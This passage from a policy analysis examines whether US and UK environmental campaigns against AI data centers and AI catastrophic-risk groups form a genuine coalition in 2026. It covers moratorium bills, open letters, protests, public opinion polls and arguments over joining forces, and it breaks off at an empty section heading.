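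The bill's prospects improved considerably in the November elections, when Democrats won control of both chambers. Voters in ten states also decided 41 ballot measures about data centers and supported some restriction or ban in all but one (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). Sanders said afterwards that Democrats had no more excuses and "must deliver". At the Food & Water Watch event on November 17, McGovern, Chellie Pingree of Maine, and newly elected members Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Pingree spoke of energy costs, the grid, dirty air and water, and people's health.

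Josh Hawley, a prominent Republican senator from Missouri, also backed a moratorium and urged his party to pass one before it lost its Senate majority. He has addressed both worries better than most supporters have. He cosponsored a bill to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills, and he opened an investigation into OpenAI after an incident in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face. At a Senate hearing, he asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue". But Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed on November 18, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*.

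The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will almost certainly have to introduce it again. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that he expects a similar proposal in the new Congress but can't tell how much support it will gain. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could veto a bill that passed, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, far more than a simple Democratic majority.

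Democratic leaders had not committed themselves before the election. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said in July that his colleagues wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not said "Don't build data centers." Hakeem Jeffries, in line to become speaker of the House, had not said by September whether he would push for a moratorium (NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming*).

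The competing bills are mostly about electricity. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make states consider charging data centers the full cost of the grid equipment they need. The House committee approved it unanimously, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version, which Schumer called "toothless". The GRID Savings Act would make sites of at least 150 megawatts cover their grid costs. Hawley's GRID Act would keep new sites of at least 20 megawatts off the grid, which could protect households from higher electricity bills but could also lead developers to install more gas turbines.

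Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is likely to take over the committee from Guthrie, may have the most influence over which approach wins. In June he supported a national moratorium until Congress could protect air, water and power bills (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). A month later he said he would first seek pollution rules, siting standards and protection for ratepayers, and keep a moratorium as an option if those failed (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). If Pallone gets those rules and drops the moratorium, environmental critics will get much of what they wanted from the bill, but catastrophic-risk advocates will get neither the freeze on construction nor federal approval of AI products.

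## What environmental and AI safety groups have done together

If Pallone drops the moratorium and offers pollution rules instead, environmental groups have little reason to refuse unless they have promised something to the people who fear an AI catastrophe, or need those people's money, staff or votes. Since 2023, several campaigns have raised both concerns in the same document or at the same protest. But groups can use similar slogans without owing each other anything, so a real coalition should pass four tests.

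1. Groups from both sides make the same demand, and it is specific enough for an official to carry out.
2. They share an organization, staff or money.
3. Environmental groups and AI safety groups, meaning organizations that work mainly on catastrophic risk, both take part. One person who holds both worries isn't enough.
4. At least one side gives up something it wants for the other's sake.

The last test, whether a group will give up part of its own agenda for the other's, is the hardest to pass. A climate group would pass it by rejecting a good clean power law because it didn't restrict dangerous models, and an AI safety group would pass it by rejecting a training cap that came with weaker air permits for gas turbines. Marching together takes effort from both groups, but neither has to give up any of its agenda to do it.

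### The open letter of 2023 and the reply

The two groups first quarreled over an open letter, later quoted in Sanders's bill, that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published in March 2023. If AI companies refused the six-month pause, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated media, liability for harm and a way to track large pools of computing power. Environmental critics could have used that tracking too, but the signers asked for nothing on energy, water or emissions.

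The signers supported their opening claim about the risks of AI by citing *Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues had questioned ever-larger models. Its authors replied within days. They agreed with some of the signers' recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought hype and fearmongering about imaginary digital minds overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, for drawing attention away from harms that companies were already causing. They wanted governments to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies responsible for what their products do.

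The two sides' stated positions were not far apart. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had asked whether language models should keep growing, and the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a six-month halt to that growth. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in their reply to the letter's reason for a halt. They saw the race to build larger models as business decisions made for profit, which governments could regulate like any others, so they had little interest in debating how fast it should go.

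The argument hardly touched on the environment. The reply listed three kinds of ongoing harm: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The list omitted energy and carbon, which the 2021 paper had discussed at length. The dispute was between researchers who study present harms from AI and people who fear future ones, and environmental organizations took no prominent part in it.

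The open letter helped inspire the protest group PauseAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Joep Meindertsma founded the group in the Dutch city of Utrecht two months after the letter, which inspired its name. The Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

### Two letters to Congress

By the end of 2025, environmental groups had called for their own moratorium. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) announced a letter asking Congress to stop the approval and construction of new data centers nationwide. The signers included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility.

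Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) lists five harms: electricity consumption, water consumption, climate change, higher electricity prices and job losses. On job losses, the signers cite an unnamed AI executive's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a forecast Dario Amodei made in 2025. They don't mention bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or extinction. The closest they come is a complaint that AI is causing "lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration".

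The signers' water figure looks much too high. They say that tripling the number of data centers would take as much water as 18.5 million households use, "simply for cooling". Epoch AI gives a figure of 17.4 billion gallons for direct water use by US data centers in 2023. Three times that amount would give each of those households less than eight gallons a day.

The list of signers is as one-sided as the text. It includes national climate organizations, river keepers, church groups and an Iowa group called 100 Grannies. The signers closest to technology policy are groups like the National Coalition Against Cryptomining and Media Alliance, and none of them is a known AI safety organization. Some signers, such as Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Los Alamos Study Group, know the subject of catastrophe well from decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, but the demands do not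 reflect that experience.

The signers would end the moratorium once Congress passed "adequate regulations" to protect communities, families, the environment and health. Congress could plausibly meet that condition with rules on water, power and siting while leaving AI models unregulated. The bill Sanders introduced three months later went beyond the letter by adding federal approval of AI products to the conditions.

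More than 520 organizations signed the June 2026 letter, more than had signed the earlier one. The passage that Food & Water Watch published repeats the earlier description of the threat word for word. The main change was that the signers now wanted to stop only new "hyperscale" (very large) data centers, instead of all new ones. That change would matter little to someone worried about dangerous training runs. The organizers name Good Jobs First, Honor the Earth and People's Action Institute among the signers, but no AI safety group.

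The organizers also launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition, which shares resources and information among local campaigns. Its members have a shared demand and contribute to one another's campaigns. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) names the eight groups on the coalition's coordinating committee. They include Our Revolution, which grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, and Third Act, which McKibben founded for older activists. The others work on environmental justice, consumer advocacy, public health or media. The coalition's partners are health, faith, labor and community organizations, and none of the eight committee members works mainly on catastrophic risk.

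Environmental groups have found some support among researchers who study AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, recommends a federal moratorium and cites the Food & Water Watch campaign as an example to follow. *Moratoriums* justifies the recommendation by the effect a moratorium would have on utility bills, water and communities. AI Now's outlook is much closer to that of the 2023 reply than to the views the reply answered.

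### The London march

The clearest case of environmental and AI safety groups organizing something together was a march in London in late February 2026. PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a British campaign, led the march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The organizers also cited support from Global Action Plan, an environmental group that coordinated several demonstrations against British data centers the same weekend.

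Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported in *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* that around 300 people attended at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. The protest was the largest on AI that Britain had seen, though it was far smaller than London's big marches for other causes. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

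The speakers and marchers had very different worries. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, and its organizing director, Irina Tavera, warned about autonomous weapons and compared AI with the early days of nuclear arms. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and barely mentioned AI. Illustrators in the crowd were angry that AI companies had used their work. One marcher told the reporter that he "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity", and many others brought up data centers and water.

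PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". But PauseAI and Pull the Plug have different demands, and neither demand is a limit on electricity. PauseAI wants a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people, to make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. Such an assembly might vote for a pause, or it might vote for cleaner data centers and let training continue.

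Lurken said that the public doesn't have to choose between present harms and less likely but very serious ones, and the march was an example. Both sides helped organize it and took part. PauseAI also made a small concession by giving other people's causes time on its platform. But one march doesn't show what either group would do if the government offered only one of them a deal.

### Humans First

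In the United States, AI safety groups have looked for allies mainly among populists. Their problem was that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. Anger at AI companies then gave safety advocates an opening, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, pointed to a declaration of AI policy priorities endorsed by Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, among others. The priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Sanders therefore connects the two movements, but his two campaigns have remained separate.

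The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, set up Humans First in early 2026 as a nonpartisan movement with one wing for the left and another for the right. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, the center gave the group an initial loan, which it would repay from donations. Two of its early organizers came from climate activism: Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and Alexander McCoy, who led the group's left wing. In March, close to 75 New Yorkers, from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists, met in a church to discuss AI. The group's main campaign at the time asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors, and did not address data centers.

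For about a month, an AI safety group financed an organization that climate organizers helped run. The partnership ended over party politics, not a disagreement about risk. In April, Humans First became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original idea was good in theory but that left and right work in completely different ways. McCoy helped separate the left wing into its own organization and then departed.

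The new Humans First took up subjects that environmental campaigners know well. It called a national day of protest against data centers for July 18, and organizers held more than 140 demonstrations in about 40 states. Texas had the most, with 18, according to Techstrong.it, which also reports that some demonstrations across the country drew a dozen people and others several dozen. Total attendance was probably a few thousand.

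The organizers asked for local decisions, more openness when officials approve projects, environmental safeguards, promises that communities can enforce, and union jobs, but not a national ban. A company could meet all of the July demands without limiting the models it trains. The protest website listed secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise as dangers of data centers, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*.

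Kremer does care about the AI systems inside the data centers. The protest announcement included a complaint about "the dangerous AI systems being built within them", and in May more than 60 Trump supporters signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. But the protests and the letter belong to separate Humans First campaigns, and people could join the protests without hearing much about the other campaign. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that most of the people interviewed at a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, knew little about Humans First except its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize that protest, had only just learned about Kremer's part in January 6 and wanted to talk about the data center.

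Some progressives had written to Spaziani beforehand because they worried about Humans First's politics. Those who came despite their concerns did so to keep a data center out of their town, not to help people who fear an AI catastrophe.

The money is the firmest link between Humans First and AI safety groups. Kremer told Transformer that the group hadn't yet repaid the Center for AI Safety and wouldn't say how much it owed. It is unclear whether there are other funders. The Washington Examiner traces the early funding to Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Kremer denies taking any money from Moskovitz and says his donations to the center stopped several years ago. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a foundation can support a nonprofit that later lends money to someone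 else. (The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, as the publication discloses.)

The center made the loan before the group turned to data centers, to support a movement meant to advance the center's own cause, and Kremer intends to pay it back. The loan is therefore not clearly a cost that AI safety people accepted for environmental campaigners.

### Public lands and the slowdown in autumn 2026

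The campaigns moved further apart in the autumn. Large conservation groups joined the opposition to data centers, among them the Wilderness Society, which works to protect federal land. Heatmap News' *Why the Wilderness Society Backs a Data Center Moratorium* (2026) covered its decision in October.

Two letters followed in November. Gladstone (2026), in *160+ Groups to Congress*, accused technology companies of "eyeing public lands as a way around growing opposition". The first letter's signers wanted Congress to pass H.R. 9939, a House bill to keep AI data centers off federal land, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *More than 160 groups urge Congress to bar AI data centers* (2026). They also wanted it to reject a Senate permitting bill that, in their view, would open that land to developers. Less than two weeks later, 115 conservation groups called for an immediate moratorium on data centers on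 public lands. They cited unresolved legal, environmental and tribal concerns and the centers' demand for water and energy, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Keeping data centers off federal land is a sensible goal for a conservation group, but it would do very little to reduce the risk from dangerous models because developers can still build on private land.

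Some AI companies were talking about slowing down during the same months. Amodei called for pacing in September and announced the delay to Anthropic's training run in November. Environmental groups could have asked Anthropic to delay its new data centers as well, or the companies to include electricity in any common limit. It is unclear whether any environmental group responded to the companies' calls. The demands in the two November letters concern land and permits, so they aren't a reply.

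| Case | Same specific demand | Shared organization or money | Groups from both sides | Cost accepted for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter and reply, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Letters to Congress, 2025 and 2026 | No | Only among environmental groups and their allies | No AI safety group among the named signers | No |
| London march | Only a slogan | Yes, for one event | Yes | A little time on the platform |
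| Humans First before April 2026 | Yes, but about political donations | Yes | Climate organizers, but no environmental organization | No |
| Humans First protests, July 2026 | No | An unpaid loan from an AI safety group | Local residents, but no known environmental partner nationally | No |
| Public lands letters, November 2026 | No | No known link | No known AI safety group | No |

### Why people oppose data centers

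Public opposition to data centers grew much faster than any of these organizations. In the summer of 2025, 42% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, according to a Common Dreams report on a poll for Heatmap, a news company that covers energy and climate. A year later the figure was 75%. In Heatmap's May 2026 poll of 4,118 registered voters, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium, Heatmap News reported. More than half of respondents held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices. Nearly half were pessimistic about how AI would affect their own lives, so a catastrophic-risk advocate might hope that fear of AI caused the rise in opposition.

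The best evidence about why people oppose AI data centers in their area comes from an April 2026 Gallup survey, which asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the rest had concerns about AI itself.

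Gallup put 14% of opponents of local data centers in a category for negative views of AI and 13% in one for specific AI concerns. Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, notes that nobody outside Gallup knows how much the two overlap, so the share who mentioned AI at all could be anywhere from 14% to 27%. At the upper end, 73% didn't mention it, slightly less than the three quarters Masley gives as a minimum. Since 71% of Americans opposed a local data center in Gallup's March survey, at most about one adult in five both opposed one and gave AI as a reason. That counts every kind of complaint about AI, so the number who had a catastrophe in mind is probably much smaller.

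Masley admits to having mixed motives in concluding that the protesters are reacting to what they have heard about water and electricity. As a supporter of AI safety, Masley would love the protests to be about dangerous AI. But the conclusion also suits Masley's longstanding argument that people exaggerate the environmental harm of data centers. The timing supports Masley's reading, since opposition to data centers jumped within a year, while the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI has hardly moved since around the release of ChatGPT.

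Experience with AI makes little difference either. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 64% of people who don't use AI opposed local data centers, compared with 60% of heavy users, even though heavy users were more optimistic about what AI would do for the country. Third Way, a center-left think tank, concluded from its research that anger at large corporations and government matters more than feelings about AI. Most of its participants were open to a data center if they believed their community would get the promised benefits.

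People give AI more weight when pollsters mention it. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked how far factors such as AI development, the environment and the local economy had influenced people's opinions. A large majority of both supporters and opponents had considered five or more factors, so someone who lists water first may also dislike what the data center is for. But "AI development" could mean job losses or bad chatbots as easily as a loss of human control.

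What people complain about may also differ from what makes them act. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomized trial with 3,467 people. According to its article in Waging Nonviolence, environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction risk came last. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower than the environment. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear was. Some caution is reasonable because the trial measured what people said they would do, and the article asks climate funders for money. Still, the results give organizers who want to draw a crowd a good reason to talk about water first, as Humans First did.

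The Climate Emergency Fund, which supports activist groups, has given over a third of its 2026 grants to campaigns about AI and data centers. The article reporting this doesn't name the recipients, so it doesn't show whether any of the money went to an AI safety group.

A poll from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to advanced AI, suggests that safety rules could reduce opposition to data centers. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that 57% of the 1,007 likely voters polled in June 2026 opposed a data center in their community with no AI-specific rules. When the same facility came with safety guardrails, opposition fell to 38% and 47% would allow it. The institute calls this majority support, although 47% is only a plurality. The question also put AI rules in people's minds, and "guardrails" sound reassuring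 whatever they contain. Even so, a 19-point drop would be awkward for environmental groups, because if AI safety groups won the rules they want, some neighbors might stop objecting to data centers that would use just as much water and electricity as before.

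## The dispute over whether the two sides should join forces

By joining forces with AI safety groups, environmental groups could lose some of their supporters. AI safety groups could in turn lose their allies if environmental groups accepted cleaner power instead of limits on computing. Each side also doubts some of the other's public claims.

### Numbers and political power

AI safety groups need allies because they have few supporters. About 200 people joined a protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, the largest on AI safety in US history, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Six months earlier, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a single data center. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m.

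Data center opponents also win some of their fights. According to a Data Center Watch count cited by Platformer, they delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of organized groups doubled to 833. SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay only three projects, but opponents also use lawsuits, zoning votes and public pressure.

Some of those victories may be worth little. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that opponents do best against early, speculative proposals that developers might never have built. Well-funded developers can also fight a rejection in court. When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000, rejected a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build.

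The threat of a construction ban can help safety advocates even if they never campaign for one, because companies may accept rules on their models to avoid it. In March, technology leaders promised the White House that they would pay for the electricity their data centers use. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman whose group Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards, thought the White House was taking a risk by relying on such limited rules. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "plan B is Bernie [Sanders] at the moment" if they fail.

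### Safety clauses in local bans

One supporter of AI safety proposed a more direct approach in June 2026. The writer didn't think a data center moratorium was good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in return for a say in what it contained. For example, the writer might ask a relative on a county commission to add a clause to a planned data center ban, barring AI companies from offering untested models in the county. The county would probably lack the authority, but a legal fight would get people asking what an "untested model" is. A statewide ballot measure could carry a similar clause, and even a losing measure would introduce many voters to the idea.

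This would require little of safety advocates, but it might not gain them much. Many states limit a ballot initiative to one subject, and a county has no staff to test models. The writer also expected that most voters wouldn't notice the safety clause. Voters who don't know about it won't defend it when a company offers to settle, and they may feel used if they find out later. Advocates could avoid that by arguing for the clause openly, as Sanders does when he lists AI safety among the conditions for ending his moratorium.

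Someone replying to the proposal pointed out that local opponents gain when a data center moves away, but people who fear a catastrophe gain nothing, and may lose if the data center moves somewhere their laws don't apply. The proposal's supporter answered that data center opponents had at least found the place where ordinary people have some power.

### One movement with several reasons

PauseAI and Pull the Plug, which jointly organized the London march, think people can campaign together without agreeing on why. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that the two sides would have to come together to make an impact. PauseAI UK considers the march a great success, but it kept a separate sign-up page and its own demands so that the public wouldn't confuse the two groups.

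*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which the AI safety and AI ethics camps relate to each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging. The London arrangement looks most like compartmentalized coexistence, because it let both groups march without settling any of their differences.

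Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, went to the march and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb", Understanding AI reports. He favors alliances on points of common interest, but felt he was supporting a general left-wing campaign against big technology companies and getting little cooperation in return. On the other side, Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, said that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

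### Masley's case against joining

Masley gives the fullest safety-side argument against an alliance. He suspects the campaign against data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he calls his opinions speculative and says he is deeply unsure.

Masley's first concern is trust. Safety advocates already ask people to believe the extraordinary claim that machines may soon outthink humanity and escape its control. If they also repeat claims about water that anyone can disprove, a skeptical listener has good reason to dismiss the rest. Such claims would also attract supporters who don't check evidence, a serious weakness in a movement that has to make judgments under great uncertainty. Masley says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads these claims, but he warns against the temptation to do so.

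Some of the claims are wrong, such as the water figure in Food & Water Watch's 2025 letter, which was much too high. But advocates can oppose a data center without repeating that figure. Researchers measured the nitrogen dioxide in Memphis, and data centers use a great deal of electricity. An alliance could agree to use only well-supported claims like these, but its members would then have to correct one another in public, which political allies usually dislike doing.

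Masley also fears that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on the industry than one who wants strict regulation of AI models. A politician who passed a moratorium could claim to have dealt with AI, and a later proposal to regulate the most capable models would then seem unnecessary. That would be a bad exchange if companies responded to the moratorium by cutting back on service to customers instead of on training.

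This could easily happen in a state or county. There are counterexamples at the federal level. Sanders put approval of AI products into the moratorium bill itself, and Hawley supports a moratorium while also investigating OpenAI. Attention to one AI issue may help another rather than crowd it out. Pallone's plan to seek pollution and ratepayer rules first is a better example of what Masley fears, because Congress could pass those rules and feel that it had answered the public's anger.

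Masley's third argument is that the campaign encourages people to think AI is useless. It is hard to believe both that a chatbot's answer is a shocking waste of electricity and that it comes from a powerful, rapidly improving technology. People who refuse to use AI for environmental reasons don't see it improve, and Masley thinks watching it improve is the easiest way to understand why it might be dangerous.

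Many opponents don't think AI is useless. Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Letter* (2026) repeats an AI executive's warning that unemployment could rise to as much as 20%, which assumes that AI can replace many workers. Fear of job losses may therefore be a better starting point than water use for a conversation about what AI can do. PauseAI's chapters have tried this with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job".

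Masley makes one large exception. He would reconsider if the campaign led to a national moratorium with strict export controls that limited China's ability to catch up, which he thinks might be good governance. Those are the two main measures in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. So his objection is mostly to a campaign that stops short of that bill, and it depends on how likely the campaign is to get that far. If p is the chance that local campaigns lead to such a law, supporting them is worthwhile when

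p × benefit of the national law > (1 − p) × harm from local bans alone

If the national law would do ten times as much good as the local bans would do harm, joining forces is worthwhile only if p is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. The November elections presumably raised p, though nobody knows by how much. Someone who doubts that a national moratorium would help at all would stay out whatever the value of p.

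### Partisan politics and the wrong rules

When Sanders announced his plans in March, another safety supporter worried that the movement would become associated with environmentalism, because the public thinks a construction ban is about water and electricity, whatever its sponsor intends. Opponents could then dismiss later rules on computing as left-wing environmentalism in disguise, making them harder to pass. The writer hoped the bill would make the idea of a pause respectable and then fail.

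The risk of a partisan label has faded since then, because opposition to data centers is no longer confined to the left. More than half of Republican voters supported a national moratorium in Heatmap's May poll, Hawley has endorsed one, and a conservative group organized the July protests. The environmental label has been much more persistent. A more practical political problem is that safety advocates and Sanders's supporters sometimes back rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a political committee led by Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the candidate Sanders had endorsed.

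In late 2022, when digital artists were protesting against AI-generated images, some people who feared an AI catastrophe wanted to support the artists' demands for tighter copyright, simply to slow AI down. One writer who shared the fear objected that AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms, and that restricting one of them changes the kind of AI that developers build. If developers could train only on works whose copyright had expired, for instance, their models might reflect the thinking of a century ago, and safety researchers could lose data they needed. The writer also warned that a badly designed rule might be very hard to replace.

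The warning also applies to data centers. A construction ban restricts compute but not algorithms, so it rewards the kind of progress that regulators find hardest to measure. The writer made an exception, however, saying that supporting crude rules from friendly groups might be desperate but sensible if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Four years later, several forecasts in earlier sections put such AI well within five years, so the exception may now apply.

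A climate organizer answered the 2022 warning with a suggestion that is still useful: safety advocates should take a well-designed proposal to these groups and work with the ones that agree. The organizer expected anger at AI to grow whatever the advocates did, and thought that staying away would only lose them the chance to influence the resulting laws.

Some safety groups have still refused to join forces. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but its leaders Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, oppose an American ban on new data centers. They argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms, or build abroad. As an example of algorithmic progress, they say training a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from about $43,000. They also call a national ban "unilateral disarmament", because data centers have military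 and economic uses and China would have no reason to follow.

They would accept limits under an international agreement that took effect only once enough countries had joined. Penalties might include export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain size. An environmental group could support such an agreement, but it would not help a town facing a construction permit next month.

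### Extinction warnings as advertising

Those on the environmental and AI ethics side who refuse to join forces do so mainly because talk of extinction seems to help AI companies. Critics call such talk "criti-hype", exaggerated criticism that promotes a technology by making it sound powerful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of human extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes much the same point. Schneier and Sanders think OpenAI and Anthropic both profit from the idea that controlling their products is the world's most important problem, even though the two companies' allies back opposite sides in elections.

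Critics also complain that such warnings draw attention away from present harms. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suggests that people may come to see the warnings as cover for harms such as copyright theft. Jones goes too far, though, in saying there is no evidence that AI could improve itself recursively, since METR concluded the same month that AI labor probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

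Pull the Plug published Jones's essay on its website seven months after marching with PauseAI. Jones is a freelance writer, so the essay may not be Pull the Plug's official view. Still, Jones attacks PauseAI's main belief in it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps and finds weaknesses in each. Investment and warnings both increased, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both, because it attracted money and alarmed people. Even if warnings did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result. Companies also talk a good deal about immediate harms, since those can damage their brands.

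In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research. So the warnings don't seem to distract individual readers. The review notes that they could still influence how institutions divide money, expertise and regulators' time, which the experiment didn't measure. An environmental group competing for the same grants or time with a senator could reasonably worry about that.

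The advertising theory also has trouble explaining the politics of 2026, when Sanders used a warning about extinction to justify halting the industry's construction. The blog post *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that the warnings are terrible marketing and that company leaders give them because they believe them. But a sincere warning can also be profitable. An alliance depends on whether the warning leads people to restrain the companies or to trust them with more power.

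Critics can also support a pause while rejecting the reason given for it. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Extinction Rebellion UK goes further than most environmental groups in its *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), which describes the London marchers as "asking for a pause" and lists a loss of control among their worries, along with energy, water and mining. PauseAI's leaders say that some people who came because of present harms had also come to support a pause by the end of the day. Masley, by contrast, went along for a while with what he read about data centers, then concluded a few months later that much of it was confused.

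Some safety advocates make the same complaint in reverse. One, asked about the London march, said that talking about present harms mostly distracts from explaining what superintelligence would be.

### Clean power in exchange for faster permits

Suppose a company plans to open a 1,000-megawatt gas-powered data center in 2029. It offers to power the site entirely from new clean sources if officials speed up its permits so it can open in 2028. At the earlier figure of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, switching from gas would avoid about 3.5 million tonnes a year at full power. Opening early would also give the company an extra year of computing, enough for about 126 training runs of 10^26 FLOP under the earlier assumptions. Someone worried only about the climate would gladly accept this offer, but someone who fears what those runs might produce would prefer no deal.

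McKibben would probably find the offer hard to refuse, because it meets his condition of new clean energy. Other environmental critics would still object. The signers of Food & Water Watch's June letter, who include a branch of McKibben's group Third Act, also want protection for communities and families, and they list job losses among the harms. Clean power would meet only part of that demand, though some signers might settle for it.

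The AI Now Institute would have the strongest grounds for refusing a clean power deal. Its *AI Regulation* insists that any data centers built must not serve technology that harms people. It would ban some uses of AI outright, including military applications and help with oil, gas and coal extraction. It also calls for independent testing and oversight of AI from data collection through training to release. Catastrophic-risk advocates want much the same access for inspectors, though to look for different dangers. Critics of the AI industry may therefore be the allies most likely to stay after such a deal, but they are also the most likely to dislike talk of extinction.

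The offer of clean power would divide the safety side as well. ControlAI doesn't support a national construction ban, and Masley thinks most communities would allow data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. An environmental group that turned down clean power for the sake of AI safety might be refusing an offer that some AI safety advocates would have accepted.

Distrust of the companies could keep the alliance together longer than loyalty would. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, kept hearing "I don't believe them" when she asked people about companies' promises on cooling, taxes and jobs. In March the industry made a smaller promise of this kind, to pay for its electricity, but voters still backed restrictions almost everywhere in November. A legal guarantee of clean power, with penalties for breaking it, would be harder to dismiss.

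For the partnership to survive a guarantee like that, both sides would need to agree on a counteroffer in advance. They might accept faster permits only in return for both new clean power and outside testing of the models the company trains at the site. Environmental groups would then have to risk losing the clean power if the company refused the testing.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

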